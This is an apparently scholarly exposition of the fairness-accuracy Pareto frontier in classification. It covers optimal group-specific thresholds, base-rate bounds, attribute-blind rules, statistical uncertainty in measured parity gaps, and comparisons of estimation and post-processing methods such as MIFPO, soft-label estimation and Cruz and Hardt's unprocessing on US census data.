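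## The best possible frontier when the probabilities are known

Liu and colleagues ranked FairPOT against three other methods. Most earlier researchers also compared methods only with one another. Such a ranking can't show how far the top method is from the Pareto frontier.

In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) worked out the form of the classifiers on the frontier when the designer knows everyone's true probability of a positive label. This probability is the share of positive labels among people with identical features, so better features would move the frontier. Zeng and colleagues extended the result, giving the optimal classifier for any permitted gap and for several other fairness measures.

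If the classifier may use the protected attribute, the optimum is a pair of group-specific thresholds. With A as the group that has the higher acceptance rate, the rule is:

- accept a member of A if their probability is above 1/2 + λ/(2 × A's share of the population)
- accept a member of B if their probability is above 1/2 − λ/(2 × B's share of the population)

With λ at zero, both thresholds are 0.5, which gives the most accurate classifier without any limit on the gap.

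### Deriving the thresholds

The rule comes from minimising a penalised error rate,

error rate + λ × (A's acceptance rate − B's acceptance rate)

Suppose there are n people, and one of them has probability q of a positive label. Rejecting this person is a mistake with probability q, and accepting them is a mistake with probability 1 − q. Accepting instead of rejecting therefore changes the expected error rate by (1 − 2q)/n.

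It also changes the gap. If group A's share of the population is a, the group has an members, and one more acceptance raises its rate by 1/(an). For a member of A, accepting lowers the total only if

1 − 2q + λ/a < 0, or q > 1/2 + λ/(2a)

For a member of B, the gap shrinks instead, so the λ term has the opposite sign. Each person adds to the total separately, so making the best choice for each one gives the best classifier overall.

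The same classifier also minimises errors under a fixed limit on the gap, when λ makes its gap equal to the limit. Any classifier with fewer errors and a gap no larger would have a lower penalised total, which is impossible because the thresholds already minimise that total.

The smaller group's threshold moves further because each acceptance changes a small group's acceptance rate more. If two thirds of people are men, as in the Adult data, λ = 0.1 raises the men's threshold to 0.575 and lowers the women's to 0.35. Sharma and colleagues show that λ never needs to exceed the larger group's share, since by then one group's threshold has reached 1 and the other's 0.

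The rule needs refining when many people have exactly the same probability, which happens if the features are a few yes-or-no answers. A threshold can then equal the probability these people share. Zeng and colleagues show that the optimal classifier may have to accept a random fraction of them.

If the ten loan applicants' scores were true probabilities, λ = 0.12 would give thresholds of 0.62 and 0.38. The lender would reject applicant 4 (0.61) and accept applicant 8 (0.45), as it did before. The expected loss of accuracy is 3.2 points, but the actual loss was 20 points because both decisions happened to be wrong. The rule is optimal on average, but with only ten applicants the actual loss can be far from the expected loss.

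### A frontier calculated by hand

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, with probabilities spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in A and between 0 and 0.8 in B. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the classifier accepts 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B, and its accuracy is 71.25%. Accuracy is this low because many people's outcomes are uncertain.

Now raise A's threshold by t and lower B's by t. (With equal groups, t is the same number as λ.) A's acceptance rate falls by t/0.8 and B's rises by the same amount, so

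gap = 0.25 − 2.5t

Rejecting someone in A with probability q, instead of accepting them, adds 2q − 1 expected errors. Adding this up for everyone between 0.5 and 0.5 + t gives t²/0.8 as a share of the group. The calculation for B is the mirror image, so

accuracy lost = t²/0.8

| t | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 25.00 | 71.25% |
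| 0.025 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 18.75 | 71.17% |
| 0.05 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 12.50 | 70.94% |
| 0.075 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 6.25 | 70.55% |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.00 | 70.00% |

Full parity lowers accuracy by 1.25 points, and halving the gap lowers it by a quarter of that, about 0.31 points. Closing the gap by randomly rejecting accepted members of A and randomly accepting rejected members of B would lower accuracy by 6.25 points.

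λ can also be read as a price. At any point on this frontier, removing one more point of the gap costs about λ points of accuracy. The price starts at zero and is only 0.1 at parity, so a lender who would give up a tenth of a point of accuracy for each point of gap should go all the way.

### Why the first steps are cheap

As Kamiran and Calders saw, changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least. A small move of the thresholds changes only those decisions. Doubling t doubles both the number of changed decisions and the average loss from each, so the total loss grows with the square of t. Menon and Williamson prove a general version of this result, in which the loss is the sum, over everyone whose decision changes, of the distance between their probability and the original threshold.

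The frontier's shape therefore depends on how many people are near the threshold. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with a single feature x spread evenly between −1 and 1. Everyone with x above some value t belongs to one group. In one version, the label is positive whenever x is above zero, so no cases are uncertain and the frontier is a straight line. In the other, the probability of a positive label rises gradually with x, and the frontier is curved.

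The straight line agrees with the earlier theory. If every probability is 0 or 1, moving the thresholds has no effect until λ reaches the smaller group's share, at which point that group's threshold reaches the end of the scale. That share is also the slope Kamiran and Calders found for a perfect classifier that can change its acceptance rate.

In the same example, a limit on the gap doesn't reduce accuracy if the perfect classifier already meets it. When t is zero, group and label coincide, so that classifier's gap is 100 points. At t = 0.5, its gap is 67 points, so it meets any limit looser than that.

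### A lower bound from base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under exact parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, meaning the share of positive labels in each group. This limit depends only on the base rates, so it can be calculated without knowing any individual's probability of a positive label.

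In their version of the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. Suppose a classifier accepts 20% of each group. It must wrongly reject at least 11.0% of the men and wrongly accept at least 8.7% of the women, a total of 19.7 points. Any other acceptance rate shared by both groups gives the same minimum total if it is between 11.3% and 31.0%, and a larger one if it is outside that range. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 9.85% or more. If the classifier is only approximately neutral, the minimum total falls by the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates.

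Zhao and Gordon's bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. Overall accuracy drops least if all the errors fall on women, who make up 32.7% of this data. It then drops by 6.4 percentage points, the same as in Kamiran and Calders's calculation for a perfect classifier.

For real classifiers the bound is loose. Zhao and Gordon used adversarial training on Adult to hide sex in a neural network's internal features, and gave that goal more and more weight:

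| Weight | Gap (points) | Sum of the two error rates (points) | Lower bound (points) | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 27.5 | 0.8 | 15.7% |
| 1 | 11.3 | 28.6 | 8.4 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 16.5 | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 16.9 | 20.1% |

As the weight rose to 5, the bound rose by almost 16 points, but the actual sum rose by only 2. The network was already making many errors because incomes are hard to predict, and it could become more neutral mostly by changing which errors it made. The same is true in the hand-calculated example. The two groups have base rates of 60% and 40%, so the bound is 20 points, but the error rates of the best neutral classifier add up to 60 points.

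The last row of the table is a failure of training. Applying the network with weight 5 to a random seven eighths of people and rejecting the rest would also give a gap of 2.8 points, with an overall error of about 17.6%.

The bound applies to parity, not to every fairness criterion. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in both groups. A perfect classifier meets that requirement whatever the base rates. But combining criteria can limit accuracy more than parity alone does. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that if base rates differ, removing all information about the group, both overall and among people with the same label, also removes everything that predicts the label. This follows for a yes-or-no decision because a group's acceptance rate is an average of its true-positive and false-positive rates, weighted by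 its base rate. If the groups share both rates but have different base rates, their acceptance rates can match only if the true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate, which means the classifier predicts the label no better than chance.

### When the classifier can't see the group

An attribute-blind classifier can't apply a threshold for each group, but the same derivation still works. The effect of an acceptance on the gap now depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group. The optimal rule is to accept someone with features x if their probability of a positive label is above

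1/2 + (λ/2) × [ P(A | x)/A's share − P(B | x)/B's share ]

If the features identify the group with certainty, this gives the same two thresholds as before. If they reveal nothing about it, the bracket is zero and the threshold stays at 0.5. Between these extremes, a person's threshold depends on which group they appear to belong to. A member of B who lives in a neighbourhood where most people belong to A faces a stricter threshold than other members of B. Lipton and colleagues observed this in their simulation, where short-haired women lost job offers.

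Limiting the gap can reduce accuracy much more when the lender cannot see group membership. In the example with two equal groups, a lender that sees only each applicant's probability of repaying still reaches 71.25% accuracy without a limit on the gap, because the group adds no information about repayment beyond that probability. However, applicants between 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely to come from either group, so changing decisions about them does not change the gap on average. The lender can narrow it only by rejecting applicants above 0.8, who all belong to A, or accepting applicants below 0.2, who all belong to B.

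To reach parity, the optimal blind rule rejects everyone between 0.8 and 0.9 and accepts everyone between 0.1 and 0.2. It still accepts people between 0.5 and 0.8 and rejects those between 0.2 and 0.5. Accuracy falls by 8.75 points, to 62.5%, which is seven times the loss with group-specific thresholds. Even halving the gap lowers accuracy by 4.1 points. Small reductions in the gap lower accuracy only slightly if, and only if, the features reveal group membership among *borderline* applicants.

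Strong applicants can be rejected in favour of weaker ones in other problems too. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, studied optimal blind predictions of a numerical outcome, such as a salary. They proved that, in general, these predictions do not preserve the order of candidates. They also found that, in some problems, the optimal blind classifier rejects a candidate when it accepts many people but accepts the same candidate when it accepts fewer.

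In *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, Hou and Zhang (2024) examined the extra error that classifiers trained on limited data make when they cannot see the group attribute. Their main results concern equality of opportunity, which requires equal true-positive rates across groups. They attribute the extra error to mistakes in predicting the missing attribute, and warn that such a classifier may have no useful accuracy left under a very strict fairness limit.

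Menon and Williamson turned their blind rule into a simple method that trains one model to predict the label and another to predict the group, then combines their outputs. Changing λ requires no retraining. On German credit data, with age above 25 as the protected attribute, the method was generally competitive with an existing method that constrains training. A lender would find it awkward to defend, though, because it requires a model built only to predict each applicant's protected attribute.

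Methods that act during training may also infer group membership without anyone intending it. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) examined PF-SMG, an algorithm that searches for classifiers balancing accuracy against the parity gap. PF-SMG had no access to sex in the Adult data. They grouped people by their estimated probability of a high income and checked whom the algorithm accepted. At a parity gap of 5 points, it applied a lower threshold to one sex and a higher one to the other, though the thresholds were not sharp.

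Wilms and Heitz also plotted a frontier for group-specific thresholds, using a logistic regression that left sex out of its features. This frontier clearly dominated PF-SMG's. They chose the best of 10,000 threshold pairs on the test data, which makes their frontier look better than it should, but the effect is probably small with 40,222 test records. Blindness to sex can't explain the whole difference, because PF-SMG was also less accurate at the point where neither method was reducing the gap, and there the best threshold is 0.5 for both sexes.

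Wilms and Heitz leave open whether a blind algorithm that has learned to imitate group-specific thresholds is legally discriminatory. If using such thresholds explicitly counts as discrimination, it is unclear why imitating them should not.

### Other utilities and other measures of fairness

Accuracy counts approving a bad loan and refusing a good one as equally serious errors, and the parity gap counts every acceptance as equally beneficial. Wilms and Heitz drop both assumptions. They let the decision-maker assign any value to each combination of decision and outcome, as long as correct decisions are worth more than incorrect ones. Each combination also has a separate value for the people affected, and the fairness score compares the groups' average benefit.

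They prove that every Pareto-optimal rule still uses one threshold per group, but it can be an upper threshold, which accepts people below it and rejects those with the highest probabilities. Upper thresholds can't be optimal if acceptance benefits everyone, or harms everyone, whatever their probability. This covers the parity gap and the gap in true-positive rates, so both frontiers consist entirely of ordinary lower thresholds. Upper thresholds can be optimal if fairness requires the same share of accepted people in each group to turn out positive.

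One of their examples uses values that would suit a medical treatment. Treatment is worth +1 to a sick patient and −1 to a healthy one, so on average it benefits only patients whose probability of illness is above 0.5. The clinic's values are +1 for treating a sick patient and −0.5 for treating a healthy one, so without a fairness requirement it treats everyone whose probability of illness is above 1/3. The average probability of illness is 45% in group 0 and 62.5% in group 1, so group 1 benefits more from the treatment.

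To narrow this difference optimally, the clinic first raises group 0's threshold, sparing patients who would probably be harmed, and lowers group 1's threshold until it treats everyone in that group, including people the treatment will probably harm. At that point the groups' average benefits still differ by about 0.18. To narrow the difference further, the clinic starts withholding treatment from the members of group 1 most likely to be ill. The clinic loses less by equalising the average benefit this way than it would with any pair of lower thresholds, but it does so mainly by making group 1 worse off, so a policy on the Pareto frontier can still be a terrible one.

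The theorem covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds, which has two requirements. Zeng and colleagues had already solved that case for ordinary accuracy, and their solution again uses a threshold for each group.

Wilms and Heitz also point out that finding the frontier takes less information than building a classifier that reaches it. Building the classifier requires an accurate estimate of each person's probability. The attribute-aware frontier depends only on the groups' sizes and the distribution of probabilities within each group, which are easier to estimate from data.

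## Estimating the frontier from a finite sample

On real data, researchers have to estimate the frontier from a limited number of people. Wilms and Heitz do this by trying a grid of thresholds on each group's scores and keeping the combinations that no other dominates. A finer grid traces the curve more closely, but a different sample of people would still give a different curve.

For example, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, evaluated one trained model on two test samples from COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. At accuracies between 62% and 66%, the trade-off curve from one sample looked less fair than the curve from the other. Someone who thought the curves came from two different methods would have preferred one method, although both came from the same model.

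### How noisy a measured gap is

Suppose a test set has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and a classifier accepts 30% of A and 20% of B. The measured gap is 10 points. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one, is

√(0.3 × 0.7/900 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.043

or 4.3 points. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, so it runs from 1.6 to 18.4 points. *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees* (2024) recommends this kind of interval, known as a Wald interval, and notes that researchers often overlook the uncertainty.

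Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, B. Doubling group A would only reduce the standard error to 4.1 points, while doubling group B would reduce it to 3.2. Accuracy is less uncertain because it is estimated from all 1,000 people. At 85% accuracy, its standard error is 1.1 points, so a point on this plot is about four times as uncertain horizontally as vertically.

On the German credit data, where the smaller group has 37 people, the standard error of the gap is 7.7 points if a classifier accepts about 30% of each group. Large datasets can have the same problem when researchers combine attributes such as race and sex into small subgroups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that ignoring sampling error leads to false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones. The Wald interval relies on an approximation that is unreliable for very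 small groups. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) instead uses Bernstein's inequality, which gives intervals that are valid at any sample size but usually wider.

Two methods tested on the same people share some of the same sampling error, so the difference between their gaps is usually more certain than either gap alone.

Keeping only a method's best test results makes the method look better than it is. Suppose a method has eleven settings, all with the same accuracy and a true gap of 10 points. If the errors in the measured gaps were independent, with a standard error of 4.3 points, the smallest measured gap would average about 3 points. A plot without dominated settings would show the setting with that gap. The effect is smaller in practice, because all the settings share a test set, but it grows with the number of settings. Fukuchi and Sakuma's plots and the FairPOT comparison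 both have this problem.

The remedy is to choose settings on validation data and evaluate them on separate test data. *OxonFair* (2024), a toolkit that adjusts a finished model's thresholds, shows why the training data can't replace a validation set. On the Adult dataset, a model with default settings made no errors on its training records, so every measure that compares error rates between groups looked perfect.

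### A frontier from soft labels

The theory already gives the form of the best thresholds, so Sharma and colleagues don't search for them on test data. Their method needs each person's group and soft label, but no other features. A soft label is the probability that a case is positive, used in place of a yes-or-no label.

Without a limit on the gap, the best decision about a person with soft label c is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. The average of these probabilities is the lowest achievable error rate, called the Bayes error. If the ten loan applicants' scores were true probabilities, the Bayes error would be 27.3%, although the lender made only one mistake in ten. The estimate from soft labels is steadier than the observed error rate because it doesn't depend on who happened to repay.

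To estimate the frontier, Sharma and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Divide the data into two separate parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate each group's share of the population. For a trial value of λ, put these shares into the rule for group-specific thresholds.
3. Apply the thresholds to the second part and measure the gap. For the error rate, start with the average soft label, which is the error from rejecting everyone, and add (1 − 2c)/n for each person accepted, where n is the number of people in the second part.
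4. Start with λ at zero. If the gap is too large, try the midpoint between zero and the larger group's share. Raise λ if the gap is still too large and lower it if the gap has reversed, halving the range each time. Every trial adds a point to the curve.

The sample has only ten applicants, so we do not split it. The first midpoint is λ = 0.25, which gives thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25. The lender then accepts three people from each group, so the search stops. The estimated error is 30.5%, 3.2 points above the Bayes error.

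(The published pseudocode moves the wrong end of the range when the gap is too large, contradicting the paper's own lemma that the gap never grows as λ rises. This is probably a misprint, because the authors report that their points cluster near a gap of zero.)

Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, and they give sample sizes sufficient for a chosen precision. Their formula shows that with λ = 0.1 and two equal groups, about 3,500 records are enough to estimate a threshold to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the number rises to about 2.2 million. These are worst-case figures, so fewer records will often be enough, but small groups make estimation much harder.

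The guarantees apply to one value of λ chosen in advance. Each new λ in the search depends on an estimated gap, so the guarantees don't yet cover the whole curve. Sharma and colleagues suggest using a fixed grid of values instead, which would allow a guarantee that holds for all grid points at once.

### Tests against four other methods

Sharma and colleagues compared their curve with those of OxonFair, MIFPO (another way to estimate a frontier) and two methods that act during training, ExpGrad and Fairret. Fairret adds a smooth penalty for unfairness. The tests used three sources of soft labels:

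- **Gaussian data.** Each combination of group and label had its own normal distribution over 100 features, so the soft labels could be calculated exactly. There were 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples.
- **CIFAR-10H.** About 50 people labelled each photograph, and the soft label was the share who chose a given set of categories. No standard fairness dataset has soft labels, so Sharma and colleagues used one division of the categories, such as animals against artefacts, as the label and another as the group.
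- **Adult.** The soft labels were the probabilities predicted by a logistic regression.

Averaged over five runs, their estimate had a lower error than ExpGrad, OxonFair and Fairret at the same gap on all three datasets. It also varied least between runs. Many of the methods had errors above the Bayes error even without a fairness requirement, which Sharma and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting. Some of a method's distance from the frontier may therefore be unrelated to neutrality.

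The Gaussian test is the most convincing because its soft labels are exact. On CIFAR-10H, each soft label is a share of 50 votes and can take only 51 values, while the guarantees assume soft labels vary continuously between 0 and 1.

The Adult result is much weaker, because errors in the logistic regression can move the estimated frontier in either direction. A model that gave everyone a 24% probability of a high income, roughly the overall rate, would be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the actual frequencies. But the estimated frontier would be a single point with 24% error, and ordinary classifiers do much better than that. An overconfident model makes the estimated error too low. If it gave everyone a probability of 0 or 1, the estimated Bayes error would be zero.

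A curve with less error than every competing method could be correct, or it could come from overconfident soft labels. The Adult test can't distinguish between these cases because it gives the best trade-off for a population in which the logistic regression's probabilities are true.

### Why MIFPO's curve is lower

In *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024) designed MIFPO for fair representations. A representation replaces people's features with new ones. If the new features have the same distribution in both groups, any classifier that uses only them is neutral. In the parity tests, MIFPO's curve had an even lower error than Sharma and colleagues' estimate in almost all cases.

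MIFPO estimates the best achievable accuracy without building a representation. It sorts each group's calibrated scores into bins, then computes the best way to merge bins from one group with bins from the other. Kozdoba and colleagues prove that an optimal representation never needs to merge two kinds of people from the same group, which keeps the problem small. On health, crime and law-school data, MIFPO found better trade-offs than an existing representation method did. The frontier was flat for the law-school data, where the two groups had similar scores.

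Sharma and colleagues say that MIFPO's curve is lower because MIFPO solves a substitute problem, whose answer is a lower bound rather than the true frontier. They warn that comparing a method with MIFPO can therefore exaggerate how much the method could improve.

The warning is reasonable, but the explanation seems incomplete, because with exact probabilities the two frontiers should be the same. If the groups' distributions differ by at most 5 points in a representation, any classifier built on it has a gap of at most 5 points, so the best representation can't beat the best classifier. It can't be worse either, because the best classifier's decisions are also a representation, with only two values.

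The difference must therefore come from errors of estimation or calculation. Kozdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their solver may miss the best solution, but that would raise MIFPO's error rather than lower it. The bins are a more likely cause. The lowest and highest bins stand for probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, so nearly certain cases count as certain and add nothing to the error. MIFPO also fits its solution to the same scores it uses to calculate the error, which makes the result somewhat optimistic.

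### Confidence intervals from one network

For each level of accuracy, Taufiq and colleagues estimate a range, instead of a single value, for the smallest gap that a chosen class of models, such as neural networks, can achieve. Restricting the class matters because the theoretical optimum may be unattainable. On the Adult dataset, none of the published methods they tried reached a frontier that earlier researchers had derived from information theory.

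Tracing a curve usually means training a separate model for each value of the neutralization parameter. Taufiq and colleagues instead train one network that takes the parameter as an extra input. The parameter varies at random during training, so the network learns a suitable classifier for each value. A user can then enter any value without retraining. Training this network took about 105 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for each of 40 separate networks.

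They then test the network on calibration data held out from training. Suppose that, with 95% confidence, one setting has at least 80% accuracy and a gap of at most 12 points. Then the smallest gap achievable at 80% accuracy is also at most 12 points, because this setting achieves that. This upper limit is valid even if the network is badly trained, but it may then be too high to be useful.

A lower limit is harder to establish, because there may be a better model that nobody has trained. Taufiq and colleagues train two ordinary networks and, if either beats the main one, move the lower limit down by the largest difference. This changed 2 of 12 trade-off curves, both on the Adult dataset. They prove that the main network's shortfall becomes negligible with enough training data, if training finds the best solution and some technical conditions hold. With limited data, however, training two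 extra networks gives only weak evidence that no better model exists.

The width of the interval depends on how it is calculated. With 1,000 calibration records, Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid at any sample size, gives an accuracy margin of ±4.3 points. The normal approximation gives about ±2.2 points at 85% accuracy.

Taufiq and colleagues used their intervals, calculated with Bernstein's inequality, to judge published methods on Adult, COMPAS, face photographs and online comments. They combined results for the parity gap, equalized odds and equal true-positive rates. The table gives the share of each method's points that were above the upper limit, and so less fair than necessary for their accuracy.

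| Method | Share above the upper limit |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% |
| RTO, a post-processing method | 35% |
| Penalty on transformed scores | 33% |
| Reductions, the approach behind ExpGrad | 21% |
| Penalty on average scores | 14% |
| KDE-fair, a penalty using smoothed score distributions | 3% |
| Separately trained networks | 2% |
| The single network | 0% |

A 95% interval can be wrong up to 5% of the time, so shares of 2% or 3% are no evidence against a method. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a share of 45%, though, and the results were similar when Taufiq and colleagues also allowed for uncertainty in each method's own points. The single network's score of 0% means little, because the intervals were built from that network. At most 3% of any method's points fell below the lower limit.

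### Dividing a sample between groups

More data would narrow these intervals, but a researcher with a fixed budget must decide how many people to sample from each group. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) answer this question for linear regression, which predicts a number, and measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' average squared errors. Their results do not directly apply to neutrality, because a model can have equal errors in both groups and still predict much higher incomes for men than for women.

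In their setting, one model must serve a red group and a blue group. A planner gives weight w to the red group's error and 1 − w to the blue group's. (This weight is not the neutralization parameter.) A model fitted to limited data has a higher weighted error than the ideal model, and Fallah and colleagues work out how large the extra error can be. If the features have the same spread in both groups, then, up to constants, it is

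d × [ w²σ_r²/n_r + (1 − w)²σ_b²/n_b ] + d × w²(1 − w)² × D² × (1/n_r + 1/n_b)

Here d is the number of features, n_r and n_b are the two groups' sample sizes, and σ_r² and σ_b² measure the noise in each group's outcomes. D measures how much the two groups' ideal models differ. Fallah and colleagues prove that no fitting method can improve on this worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

The first term comes from uncertainty about how the features predict outcomes. To minimise it, the planner should sample more from the group with the larger weight or the noisier outcomes. If the weights are equal and σ_r is twice σ_b, two thirds of the sample should come from the red group.

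The second term comes from uncertainty about each group's feature distribution, and it is smallest when the samples are equal in size. It disappears if the planner already knows those distributions, as a lender might if it has everyone's application forms but few repayment records. Otherwise, the more the groups differ, the more evenly the planner should sample them, even if one group has most of the weight.

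Simulations agreed with both rules. With known feature distributions, the best red share was about 71%, close to the predicted 73%. With unknown distributions, the best share moved towards one half as the groups became more different.

Even when the total loss is small, each group's error can change by a larger amount. Near the planner's optimum, a slight change in the model can raise one group's error and lower the other's by amounts that cancel in the weighted total. The total loss therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the changes for each group shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. Fallah and colleagues prove that, in one version of the model, estimation error lowers a given group's prediction error nearly half the time in large samples.

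They also prove a bound that holds for every w at once, so a planner can look at the whole curve before choosing a weight. An October 2026 revision finds similar effects in logistic regression, but still measures unfairness by differences in error.

The standard-error formula for a parity gap gives the best way to divide a test sample between the groups. In the earlier example, testing 500 people from each group instead of 900 and 100 would reduce the standard error of the gap from 4.3 to 2.7 points. The estimate of overall accuracy would then need to be weighted by the groups' real shares, which would raise its standard error from 1.1 to 1.4 points if both groups had 85% accuracy.

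## Group-specific thresholds against other methods on US census surveys

If a classifier's scores are exact probabilities, group-specific thresholds trace the whole Pareto frontier. Real scores are estimates, so a method that changes the data or the training might do better. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this with 11,000 models, most of them trained on US census surveys. Thresholds applied to the most accurate model matched or dominated every other method they tried.

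Their fairness criterion was equalized odds, not neutrality. They measured its violation as the largest difference between any two groups in either true-positive or false-positive rates. For the ten loan applicants, a cut-off of 0.5 accepts every repayer in both groups. It also accepts one of the two non-repayers in group A and none of the three in group B, so the violation is 50 percentage points. The neutral lender, with cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.40, has no parity gap, but the violation is still 33 points because it rejects one of group A's three repayers and none of group B's.

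### How unprocessing works

Hardt and two colleagues had proposed post-processing for equalized odds seven years earlier, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes distorted these comparisons.

One mistake was that researchers usually required post-processing to satisfy equalized odds exactly but let the rival methods leave some difference between the groups. Exact equality can greatly reduce accuracy. If a model predicts well for one group and badly for another, the only way to give both the same error rates may be to decide some cases in the first group at random. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best decision rule for any permitted violation of equalized odds. In one of their examples, allowing a violation of 5 points removed the need for random decisions.

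The other mistake was to compare methods built on different models. If a new method uses boosted trees and the post-processing baseline uses logistic regression, the result mostly shows that boosted trees predict better. The comparison that put the neutral support vector machine ahead in 2014 had the same weakness.

The proposed remedy, unprocessing, takes any trained model, including one trained under a fairness constraint, keeps its scores, and resets each group's threshold to maximize accuracy. The result is the most accurate unconstrained classifier those scores allow.

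The original ten-applicant lender is 90% accurate with a gap of 40 points, and the neutral version is 70% accurate with no gap, so neither is better on both measures. Resetting the neutral lender's cut-offs for accuracy alone brings it back to 90%, which shows that the two lenders have the same model and differ only in their cut-offs. If a third lender's model reached only 80% after the same reset, its scores would be worse, and Cruz and Hardt would expect it to do worse at every level of fairness too.

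Unprocessing barely changes a model trained without a fairness constraint. Such models tend to be calibrated within each group, and Cruz and Hardt prove that calibrated scores have the same best threshold in every group.

### A thousand models per dataset

The main data come from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. One of the five prediction tasks, income, is a modern, much larger version of the Adult dataset. The protected attribute is race, with four groups: White, Black, Asian and Other.

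Cruz and Hardt used four ordinary learning algorithms: boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They combined these with two pre-processing methods (learned fair representations and a correlation remover) and three in-processing methods (ExpGrad, a related grid search, and FairGBM, a version of boosted trees with fairness constraints). Some pairings are impossible, which left 20 combinations, including the four algorithms on their own. They trained each combination 50 times with randomly chosen settings, for a total of 1,000 models per dataset.

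They then unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data, picked the most accurate one, and calculated its best decision rule for each permitted level of violation, in steps of one point. They plotted the resulting curve against all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

| Task | Records | Most accurate model after unprocessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Boosted trees | 82.1% |
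| Health insurance coverage | 1.1 million | Boosted trees | 80.8% |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Boosted trees with correlation remover | 71.3% |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Boosted trees with grid search | 77.0% |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Boosted trees with correlation remover | 83.1% |

On all five tasks, the curve dominated or matched every other model, within 95% confidence intervals. ExpGrad and FairGBM were the best of the other methods. Learned fair representations could reach a low violation, but with a large loss of accuracy.

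The design favored the other methods, since any of the 1,000 models could have scored above the curve on the test set by luck. Cruz and Hardt chose the thresholded model and its thresholds on validation data, so it did not have this advantage.

One repeat of the experiment used only the two largest racial groups, which should be easier for the in-processing methods, and another used a medical survey of 49,075 records. The conclusion was the same, but these tests are weaker. With two groups, the most accurate model for employment or change of address had a violation below one point before any correction, so there was almost nothing to fix. On the medical survey, the confidence intervals were wide.

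In three of the five main tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to the method having found better scores, and they note that some fairness methods use far more computing time, which may help. ExpGrad took about ten times as long to train as plain boosted trees, while solving for the thresholds usually took a few seconds. The study tested taking the most accurate scores from any source and then applying thresholds, so it doesn't quite show that one should train without regard to fairness and adjust afterwards.

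### Why thresholds are hard to beat

If two people in the same group have the same true probability of a positive label, accepting either one has the same expected effect on accuracy and on the group's error and acceptance rates. When scores are close to the true probabilities, a fairness method therefore can't gain much by treating these two people differently. It can outperform group-specific thresholds only by producing better scores, and unprocessing allows thresholds to be applied to those scores too.

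Hardt and colleagues proved a version of this in 2016, showing that post-processing scores is close to optimal for equalized odds if the scores are close to the true probabilities in squared error. The theorem guarantees little when the scores are poor. Woodworth and colleagues constructed examples in 2017 in which post-processing does much worse than the best fair classifier. Cruz and Hardt found no such case among their models, probably because boosted trees trained on very large tables produce scores near the true probabilities. They did not test images or text, and they suggest that scores may be further from optimal on smaller datasets such as the medical survey.

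Group-specific thresholds also require the protected attribute at decision time and permission to use it. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) notes that ExpGrad can make decisions without the attribute. US lenders are not allowed to use race in credit decisions, so they could use ExpGrad but not Cruz and Hardt's winning method.

Post-processing without the group attribute is possible but requires a different technique. The 2024 framework adjusts the combined predictions of label and group, much as Menon and Williamson did. *FRAPPE* (2023) instead trains a small module to correct a finished model's outputs, and reports trade-offs as good as those of the in-processing methods it adapts. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a similar result for a learned offset, which nearly matched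 the trade-off of adversarial training on Adult, German credit and COMPAS. These results suggest that intervening after training need not worsen the trade-off, but they don't extend Cruz and Hardt's dominance claim to blind classifiers.

### From equalized odds to neutrality

The theoretical argument also applies to neutrality, and is simpler there. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that the best rule under parity has the same form as under equal true-positive rates or equal false-positive rates alone. Equalized odds can force random decisions because it requires two rates to match at once, while parity requires only one. Unprocessing also works unchanged, since it does not depend on the constraint the model was trained under.

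Cruz and Hardt did not report parity gaps, so their numbers can't be used to compare the methods on neutrality. The direct evidence on neutrality comes from smaller comparisons. Group offsets dominated two-naive-Bayes and the modified prejudice remover in Kamishima and colleagues' experiments, and Wilms and Heitz found that thresholds dominated an in-processing method on Adult.

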